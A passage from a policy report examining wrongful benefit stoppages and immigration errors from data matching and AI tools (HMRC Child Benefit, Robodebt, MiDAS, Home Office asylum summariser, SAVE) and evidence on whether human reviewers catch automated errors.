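Estimates of how many families wrongly lost their payments range from "over 8000" to more than 17,000. Most of the higher figures came from HMRC. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, gave a figure of 14,994 eligible claimants at the end of November. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that the number had reached 17,048, or 71% of the total. The Detail also reported more than 17,000.

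HMRC then found that its records were wrong. The earlier figures included cases that it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter Marks sent in March. The journalists had reported the official numbers correctly. Marks later published a corrected series, rounded to the nearest hundred.

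| End of month | Eligible, as first announced | Eligible, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |

The low figure comes from a news release in which the National Audit Office says that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. It appears to include only the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through an enquiry, and not the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared. HMRC had stopped their payments too, so the full count in April was 14,156. By 27 July it had risen to about 14,400 as HMRC closed more cases and reversed some of its decisions. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, said in January that HMRC could not completely separate the two groups, so the total is more reliable than the split between them.

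The share of suspended claimants whom HMRC had found ineligible also rose, from 4.3% in The Detail's report at the end of November to 39% by July. Eligible parents had a strong reason to reply at once, while HMRC made most of its findings of ineligibility in January and February. The first closed cases will therefore tend to understate how many real overpayments a matching scheme finds.

Even the 39% is uncertain. HMRC ends a claim when the person does not reply, so the ineligible group may include entitled parents who moved house or, like Pearson at first, distrusted the letter. Some have since asked HMRC to reconsider, which helped reduce the group from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of the findings against them on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

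### The defence of matching, and the restart

HMRC's main defence is that the matching worked. It identified about 9,300 people receiving money they were not entitled to, and HMRC estimates the savings at £60 million. That is more than £6,000 per ineligible claimant, or over four years of payments for one child, so the estimate presumably includes years of future payments that HMRC would otherwise have made. The estimate does not subtract the cost of running the scheme or fixing it.

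The alternatives also have drawbacks. HMRC could ask all 6.9 million families to prove regularly that they still live in the UK, but this would bother far more people than enquiring into fewer than 2% of them. If it did nothing, it would keep losing money to people who have moved away. Child Benefit fraud and error cost an estimated £270 million in 2024–25, though emigration accounts for only part of this. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) puts the losses across the UK government at £55 billion to £81 billion a year. The National Audit Office accepts this reasoning and wants HMRC to keep trying new methods.

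These are good reasons to match data, but they do not justify stopping payments before claimants reply. If HMRC had paid all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month while it waited for replies, it would have cost about £1.1 million at 2026–27 rates if each had one child, and £1.8 million if each had two. That is at most about 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money afterwards. Most of the 14,400 eligible families might never have missed a payment.

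HMRC adopted this approach when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to send evidence before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. The payroll check comes first again. The Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. The payroll check still cannot clear parents who are self-employed or have no job.

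By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in nearly half of those closed, according to Marks. That share may still rise if eligible parents are again the quickest to reply, because their cases would close first. HMRC has since moved the scheme into normal operation, but expects it to save less than the £350 million forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to search a longer period of travel history. A longer search was also one of the changes that preceded the problems in 2025, but this time the change is planned and includes checks to exclude absences from before the claim began. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announces a further parliamentary inquiry, which took written evidence until 3 July.

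### Robodebt: the right income in the wrong weeks

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that accurate data about the right person can still produce a false debt. The government compared benefit recipients' reported earnings with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided this total by 26 and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight.

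Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and claims no benefit during that time. She then has no work for 16 fortnights and correctly reports an income of zero. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, the software concludes that she received A$175 too much in each of the 16 fortnights. She now appears to owe A$2,800, although every figure she reported was true and the tax office had her income right. (The benefit rule and the amounts are invented.)

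Officials had used averaging before, but they had also asked employers for payslips. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging would be unlawful. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

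The government was right that some recipients had under-reported their earnings, and a mismatch with tax records was a sensible reason to look more closely. But the average could not identify those recipients, because it produced the same kind of discrepancy for anyone with irregular work.

### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records and followed programmed rules when they differed. It could issue accusations of fraud, a much more serious finding than an overpayment because fraud requires intent. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of up to four times the amount.

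Claimants described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had deliberately given false information. The agency often posted the questionnaire to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the person did not answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud. MiDAS also spread wages evenly over a quarter, so it could create the same false discrepancies as Robodebt.

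The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 made entirely by software were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Some of these people may still have been overpaid, since a claimant can make an honest mistake. The agency could have defended asking them to repay the money, but it could not infer intent from a difference between two records.

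### Samagra Vedika: a stranger's car

Telangana's Samagra Vedika matches records from about 30 government departments to build a profile of each household. The state used it to find people with cards for subsidised food who seemed too well off to qualify, for instance because they owned a car.

Al Jazeera's *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that Bismillah Bee's family lost its card because the records showed that her husband, Syed Ali, owned a car. He had been a rickshaw puller. The car belonged to a man named Syed Hyder Ali.

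In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check about 1.9 million cancelled cards in the field. Al Jazeera reports that nearly 492,000 people applied for a review. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 of these applications. They found 15,471 of the applicants eligible, or 7.5%, and upheld the other cancellations. This is poor evidence of the software's error rate, because the state also cancelled cards for other reasons and most people who lost one did not apply. But if the 7.5% held for all 1.9 million cards, about 143,000 households would have lost cheap food by mistake.

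### Four causes of a wrongly stopped payment

The four schemes are often grouped together as failures of automation, but they went wrong at different points.

| Scheme | Source data | Match | Rule | If the person does not reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit | Untaken flights, missing return journeys | Usually right, with some misattributed trips | No recorded return suggests emigration | HMRC stopped payment before asking, then ended the claim |
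| Robodebt | Mostly accurate annual income | Not the main problem | Average income counts as actual income | The debt stands |
| MiDAS | Genuine and false discrepancies | Not the main problem | A discrepancy suggests fraud | The software records fraud |
| Samagra Vedika | Records of varying quality | Confused people with similar names | Car owners do not qualify | The state had often cancelled the card without notice |

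More accurate matching would have helped Bismillah Bee and perhaps Tina Pearson. Better AI could make the most difference in cases like these, for instance by flagging that a rickshaw puller is unlikely to own a car. It would not have helped the woman with sepsis, because the booking really was hers. It would not have helped the student in the Robodebt example either, because an AI tool that read her tax record perfectly would have passed the same A$13,000 to the same faulty rule.

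Better source data would have prevented many of the Child Benefit errors. Ferry records show some of the missing returns, and a list of passengers who boarded would exclude the cancelled trips. Robodebt lacked fortnightly income data, which employers had but the government had largely stopped requesting. Michigan needed a different rule for finding fraud, because no database records whether a claimant meant to deceive.

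In every scheme, it matters what happens when people don't reply, whatever caused the error. HMRC's new month of notice protects parents whose flights were cancelled as well as parents whom the Home Office has confused with someone else. But notice helps only if people receive it and can produce the evidence. MiDAS gave claimants ten days to reply, and often sent the notice to an account they no longer checked. Robodebt recipients could reply before they owed anything, but many would have needed payslips from employers they had left years earlier.

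## Immigration: summaries, translations and status records

People who flee persecution often bring few documents, so an asylum claim may depend mostly on what the applicant says in an interview. Officials compare the interview with written statements and other evidence, and may treat a contradiction as a sign of lying. A wrong word in a translation or a missing date in a summary can therefore do more damage than in most benefit claims, and a wrongful deportation is much harder to reverse than a stopped payment.

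Language models and similar AI tools produce the summaries and translations discussed here. The errors in immigration status databases came mainly from outdated or wrongly linked records, not from AI.

### The pilot of the asylum summariser

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a two-phase pilot. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 did not. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Both phases took place in the same two offices, which the department chose because they were available.

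Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those who had a summary spent 23 fewer minutes (32%) reviewing the transcript on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way.

The department then had reviewers assess the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups. The reviewers upheld a similar share in each group, and none of the faults they recorded related to the tool. The evaluation concludes that the tool did not affect decision quality.

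The pilot is weak evidence that the summaries are safe, because it tested the software together with a complete human check: specialists had removed the summaries they considered faulty. That check would hardly be practical for the Home Office in normal use, since comparing a summary with a 50-page transcript probably takes longer than the 23 minutes the summary saves.

The samples were also too small to reliably detect even a doubling in the share of the worst decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, gives the results of routine quality checks for the year to March 2025, which covers the pilot. About 7% of decisions fell into the lowest category, which includes outcomes that are probably wrong. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed, but it was fewer than the full 429. Even if all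 429 had been reviewed, the group without the tool would have made only about 7 such decisions at that rate. The group with the tool could have made 47, or 14%, and the difference would still have missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The quality scores are not very reliable either. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office put the figure at 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. When senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' work on decisions in the year to March 2025, they found only 28% of it satisfactory.

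The department asked 11 people who used the summaries whether the summaries had influenced decisions, and none thought so. But if a summary left out a fact and the interviewees never saw it, they could hardly report how the omission affected them.

The finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which critics of the tool often cite, is also weak evidence. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% represents six people. Even if the 26 had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 42%. The survey after the second phase drew only six replies, and the Home Office left them out.

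The pilot supports some narrower conclusions. The tool probably saves time, although participants recorded their own times. Most of the 26 respondents said it helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. Specialists found a fault in 9% of the summaries. The evaluation identifies no asylum claim whose outcome changed because of a summary, but it could easily have missed one.

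### From pilot to live use

The Home Office put the summariser into general use in April 2026, before it had settled how to monitor it. On 20 April, the minister answered an MP's question about the accuracy of the asylum tools. The answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), gave the pilot's 9% and 23% as error rates, although the second figure measures confidence. On 28 April, Norris wrote that the summariser had become operational the previous day and that its evaluation and feedback arrangements were still "being set out".

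Home Office specialists have since checked a sample of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results, based on the department's replies to information requests. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Specialists reviewed 56 doubtful summaries again and failed 30 of them.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
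|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |

The 15% figure is probably fairer if the second review was meant to correct the first. The two reviews used different criteria, so the increase from 9% could come from a stricter test. It could also mean that the tool performs worse in live use, as campaigners believe.

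The newer test seems less strict about omissions. Specialists also score each summary for relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. If an applicant describes two arrests and the summary mentions only one, the summary could still pass if it is consistent with the transcript and the specialist finds it useful for orientation. Critics of the neutral view point out that every summary includes some facts and omits others, so a test of summaries needs to examine which facts were included and omitted.

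It is also unclear what share of all summaries the sample covered. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts it at 0.3%, assuming about 70,000 cases in four months. That total seems too high, because Tuckett reports that fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for an initial decision in November 2025. But even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked 2% of them. According to Illingworth, a feedback inbox for caseworkers received seven reports in the same four months. If 15% of 10,000 summaries were faulty, there would have been 1,500 faulty summaries and only seven reports.

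Appeals could reveal harmful errors that the sampling misses. But Tuckett found that since moving to its current casework database, Atlas, the Home Office had been unable to tell decision-making units the outcomes of appeals against their decisions. The department expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. This is hard to reconcile with the pilot's results, which measured time saved on reading transcripts. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, since a caseworker returning to a case after several weeks may read the transcript faster with a summary beside it.

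There is no sign yet that applicants get faster decisions. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports Open Rights Group's finding that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. The summariser is unlikely to have caused this, because the department was also losing many experienced staff. But applicants wait months for a decision, so saving 23 minutes makes little difference to them.

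Outsiders cannot yet answer these questions. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the UK information regulator, allowed the department to withhold further information about how it evaluated the pilot. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the borders inspector is considering an investigation and that the department has promised to publish updated evaluations. The tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A newer model might well make fewer errors, but someone would have to test it for omissions too.

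### The policy search tool

The Home Office's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' home countries by searching and summarising the department's policy notes. In a pilot from October to December 2024, 50 decision-makers with the tool logged 270 cases and 30 without it logged 214. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries. Of the 39 people who answered the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the notes accurately, but only 54% said they would keep using it.

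All asylum decision-makers had access to the tool by July 2025. When the inspectors surveyed them that summer, 95 of 252 had used it. Tuckett called its effectiveness and reliability "varied". In April 2026 Norris said specialists were still testing the tool, but by August another minister had confirmed that this testing had ended, according to EIN.

A wrong answer about a country could affect many applicants from it, whereas a bad interview summary affects one person. The wrong answer is also easier to discover, because the Home Office publishes the country notes and an applicant's lawyer can check them.

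In the same survey, 38 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the approved ones. Inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. Quality checks on the approved tools would not cover such use.

### Translation and the record of an interview

A mistranslation is especially harmful when it affects only one of two documents that officials compare. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US court had rejected. In her interviews she said she had gone through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The judge had treated the discrepancy as a reason to refuse the claim, so in this case a preprocessing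 error changed the outcome.

Dates can go wrong in a similar way. Afghanistan's traditional solar calendar starts its year in March, and 20 Dey 1399 was 9 January 2021. A common shortcut, adding 621 to the year, works from March to December but gives 2020 for this date. If an interpreter converted the date correctly in the interview and software used the shortcut on a written statement, the applicant would appear to have changed the date by a year. Software that highlights word-for-word differences between statements, which the European Commission's draft would exempt from the strict rules, would then direct the official to the discrepancy, even though the applicant gave the same date both times.

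AI translation does not always cause problems. In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) describes a UK asylum appeal by a man who said he belonged to Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood. A witness had written a supporting letter in Arabic and translated it with ChatGPT. The judge noticed the use of ChatGPT because the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format". The witness explained that his daughter had compared the translation with the original. The Home Office's representative did not argue that the use of AI made the letter less credible, but argued that the witness's evidence went further than the applicant's own account of his involvement.

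Translation can create the same problem, although it played no part in that objection. If a word for "respected" is translated as "leading", a supporter may seem to be a party official, and the witness may seem to be exaggerating. The daughter's check was a sensible precaution, but many applicants have no relative who reads both languages well.

Interview records can be poor even when no software is involved. In the year to October 2025, only 64% of the UK asylum interviews that Home Office staff checked were satisfactory. Inspectors who read case files found that interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts. More than 80% of the decision-makers in Tuckett's survey did not agree that the standard two-hour slot was long enough. Between October 2024 and June 2025, almost 18% of completed interviews needed a follow-up interview.

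Even an accurate summary will lack facts that the interviewer failed to ask about, and a better language model cannot supply them. If the tool freed 23 minutes per case and the Home Office used that time for longer interviews, applicants might be better off despite some faulty summaries. The pilot did not examine how staff used the time they saved.

### Tools that sort applications and evidence

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has listed an "evidence classifier" among its AI tools. The tool labels the pages of digital case files so that officers can find a document, such as a birth certificate, without scrolling through the whole file. If the classifier mislabels a marriage certificate, an officer may ask the couple for a document they have already sent. The request would delay the case but probably not change the outcome, unless the couple missed the deadline for replying.

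USCIS has also listed software that compares the text of asylum applications to find stories that people may have copied. This is riskier because two honest applicants may use similar wording if the same person helped them fill in their forms, which may lead an officer to suspect both of fraud.

Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a model based on past decisions. The model can clear simple applications on some requirements, but only an officer can refuse one. The department also uses Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays details from many applications together so officers can review them faster. The department says Chinook contains no AI.

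In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit partly because the officer had used Chinook. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but held that the issue was whether the officer's decision was reasonable, and upheld the refusal. The case shows a limit of judging only the final decision, because if the officer's spreadsheet leaves out a relevant fact and nobody notices, the refusal may still look reasonable to a court. The case is not evidence that Chinook made a mistake.

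### Merged identities in Home Office records

In March 2024 the Guardian reported, citing leaked documents, that the Home Office's Atlas database had incorrect names, photographs or immigration statuses for more than 76,000 people. Officials used the term "merged identities" for one of the problems, false matches that linked the personal details or biometric data of two or more people.

Such an error can matter even if the person has no application pending. The UK has largely replaced physical residence permits with online records, which people now use to prove to employers and landlords that they may work or rent a home. Someone whose record shows a stranger's photograph may lose a job offer even though nobody has made a decision about their immigration status. However, most of the 76,000 people with faulty records may never have suffered a loss.

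### SAVE and citizens who look like foreigners

For about 40 years, US agencies have used a federal system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and encouraged states to run their entire voter lists through it. By September 2026, 26 states had used SAVE to check more than 65 million voters, and it had flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

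News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) covers an examination of the SAVE system in which 22% of the people flagged turned out to be citizens. If the same share applied nationwide, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 people, or about one in 10,000 of the voters checked. The 22% figure matters more to an official deciding what to do about someone on the list, because it is the share of flagged people who are citizens.

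Local figures vary widely. In Denton County, Texas, 12 of 84 flagged voters had proved their citizenship, an error rate of at least 14%, The Texas Tribune reports. The rate could be higher because some citizens may not have replied. Travis County said a state agency had already verified the citizenship of 65 of its 97 flagged voters, or 67%, according to The Washington Times (2026). But in Democracy Docket's *Trump’s Voter Citizenship Database Is ‘Flawed’ and Could Lead to Disenfranchisement*, the county's registration director puts the share who had registered through that agency at about 25%. The two Travis County figures may count different things, and neither is a good estimate for the whole country.

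The main known cause of these errors is outdated data about the right person. PolitiFact explains that the Social Security Administration has historically relied on immigrants to report in person that they have become citizens, so its records may still list a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. Outdated citizenship records also caused many of E-Verify's false mismatches. USCIS, which runs SAVE, says its staff manually check for inconsistencies when the system flags someone who claims to be a citizen, but it has still had to correct results it sent to several states.

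In June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded system, ruling that it violated privacy and administrative law. She wrote that officials had used citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable", according to The Texas Tribune. On 25 September, the Supreme Court let the government use the system again while the case continues. The majority said Sooknanan's order interfered with lawful checks on individual voters before the midterm elections, so the ruling does not establish that the data is accurate.

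The effect of a wrong flag on a voter depended on the state. Missouri told county officials to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the flags, and hundreds of people who were wrongly flagged lost their right to vote for a time. In Denton County, Sofia Minotti, who was born in Argentina and had been a citizen for years, had to send proof of her citizenship. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reports that, five weeks before the elections, the search had not led to large purges of voter lists. Federal law helped limit the damage by barring states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election.

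## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many agencies rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office requires asylum decision-makers to read all the evidence, and DWP trains its staff not to simply accept the code its software assigns to an illness. These safeguards protect applicants only if staff notice when the software is wrong.

Reviewers can accept a wrong value or fail to notice that something is missing, and Ana Petrova's caseworker did both. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) traces this distinction to Mosier and colleagues, who named automation bias. The caseworker could have corrected Ana's pay figure by opening the payslip, but nothing on her screen pointed to the employer's letter. A recruiter's search results likewise give no sign of the applicants missing from them.

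### The cost of checking

Reviewers who read less of the source save time but also check less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks more productive but leaves the two errors for someone else to deal with.

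Lijo also calculates how long a sensible worker would check. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average and fixing it takes R minutes, while an error that nobody finds costs c minutes later. If the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), checking is worthwhile only when q is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q/q†).

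With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q† is about 0.85%. If the software that reads payslips gets 5% of files wrong, a caseworker should spend about nine minutes checking each file, and she will miss 17% of the errors. If better software gets only 1% wrong, she should spend less than a minute per file, and she will miss 85%. In both cases 0.85% of all files end up wrong, so the better software makes the office faster but no more accurate. Real caseworkers do not calculate their checking time this way, but the model gives a reason to expect that people will catch a smaller share of errors as tools improve.

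The result also depends on whose losses the caseworker considers. A wrongful refusal may harm Ana far more than losing 600 minutes would, but a caseworker whose manager counts closed cases may bear little of that harm. If the caseworker treats an error as a loss of only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10%, and she has no reason to check the output of either payslip reader.

The same approach can compare the time saved with the time lost to errors. The Home Office's asylum summaries saved 23 minutes per case. If they caused one extra wrong decision in every 100 cases (an invented rate), the department would save 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours, for each extra wrong decision. Lawyers, officials and judges could easily spend that long on one appeal.

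Checking AI output sometimes takes longer than doing the work by hand. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would writing their own.

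### Wrong values that reviewers could see

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 crowdworkers on a task much like checking extracted fields. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI" above it, and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors. The results cover seven tables per person, four of them shown with a wrong value.

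| Error | Share caught | Similar error on a payslip |
|---|---:|---|
| Misread digits | 82% | €1,840 instead of €1,640 |
| Correct number from the wrong row or column | about 77% | Pay for the year so far entered as monthly pay |
| Value that breaks a rule in the instructions | 31% | A one-off bonus counted as regular income |

People were fairly good at comparing numbers but poor at applying a rule, which is also where language models make more mistakes.

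An office might do worse than the 82%. Participants had the table in front of them, while Ana's caseworker would have had to open a scan. Participants also had reason to stay alert because more than half of the values were wrong, while someone who finds one error in 50 files may stop checking. An office might also do better, because its staff know the rules and the consequences. The experiment does not show how many mistakes people would have made without a suggested value, because everyone saw one.

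Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through than the others but also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on their attitudes a week earlier, those who liked AI missed more errors.

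Reviewers can add more errors than they remove by wrongly rejecting correct values, because most values are correct. Suppose software gets 200 of 10,000 files wrong. Reviewers fix 80% of these but introduce an error into 2% of the correct files. They remove 160 errors and add 196, so the office ends up with 236 wrong files instead of 200. With the same software error rate and correction rate, review helps only if reviewers introduce errors into fewer than about 1.6% of the correct files.

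Professionals also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied 27 radiologists who rated mammograms on a standard scale for breast cancer risk. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

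| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, but part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them. Rating a mammogram also takes much more judgement than reading a payslip. The study is probably a better guide to how people would check a code for an illness or a doubtful record match, where the answer is not printed on a page.

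*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of nine readers examining brain scans, found that experience protected readers from the AI's errors. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI, while very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way. However, each experience group gave only 30 of these ratings with AI and 30 without.

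Other evidence suggests that software assistance can harm the performance of skilled people more than that of less skilled people. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The software raised the share of cancers that the least discriminating readers found by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating readers.

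People may be no more gullible about AI than about human experts. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues also describe, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A caseworker might therefore trust a clerk's typing error as readily as a software misreading. This supports the argument that the tool should be compared with the clerk it replaces.

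### Information missing from the file

Less evidence exists on how well people notice omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments, most of them positive, from ten physicians on AI summaries of patient records. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than something the AI had made up. The physicians evidently noticed some omissions, but their comments, like those from users in the asylum pilot, cannot show how many went unnoticed.

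Omissions may not always be harder for people to find than wrong statements. In a study by Biro and colleagues that planted errors for physicians to find, the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Fox and colleagues, who cite that study, found that their own AI checkers did little better than chance on omissions.

One possible explanation is that physicians know what a medical note should contain, so a missing allergy section looks odd to them. Ana's caseworker would probably have noticed a missing payslip too, but had no reason to expect a letter from Ana's employer. If this is right, reviewers will catch omissions of standard information fairly well but will often miss the unusual facts that make one applicant's case different.

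### Evidence that people do better with AI

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI that helps people analyse data. It reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count of nine is approximate, because the list names one study twice and the breakdown adds up to ten.

All four studies that found no automation bias tested professionals on tasks from their own work. Five of the studies that did find it used crowdworkers who had no stake in the answer. Three others tested professionals on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check properly.

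This is a good reason not to apply results from crowdworkers directly to caseworkers. But a count of studies doesn't account for their size or quality of design, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. The radiologists misled by wrong ratings were also professionals, doing something close to their normal work. And a caseworker with a daily quota may lack an incentive to check properly.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot that explains the rules of US benefit programmes. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, but use tended to decline over time. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that newer staff benefited most. Some of the evaluators work for Nava, which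 developed the chatbot.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food assistance, describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions, but the benefit depended on its accuracy. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) focuses on non-profit caseworkers, who help clients with benefit programmes rather than decide claims. A chatbot that explains rules also differs from software that reads payslips. Still, Beck and colleagues' participants did worst at applying rules, so AI that explains them could help reviewers.

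In hiring, people seem to benefit from good AI output and pass on the faults of bad output. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen using reports from AI-led interviews had a pass rate in final interviews about 20 percentage points higher than finalists chosen by screening CVs. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose equally across groups. None of these studies tested whether recruiters notice a wrong entry in a candidate's record.

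### The default-judgment study

The experiment closest to document preprocessing comes from the US courts. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can win by default, but the court must still check the creditor's paperwork. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, research attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 default judgments won by companies that buy up debts. About 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and 10% had defects that should have led to a smaller one. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court's human reviewers, working without AI, had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

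The researchers built an assistant that runs OCR and then searches for the pages relevant to each requirement. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the passages it needs, and the software discards any it cannot find in the original filing. After this check, the model assesses whether the case meets the requirement and links to the passages it relied on. If it finds too little evidence, it flags the requirement for the reviewer.

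The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
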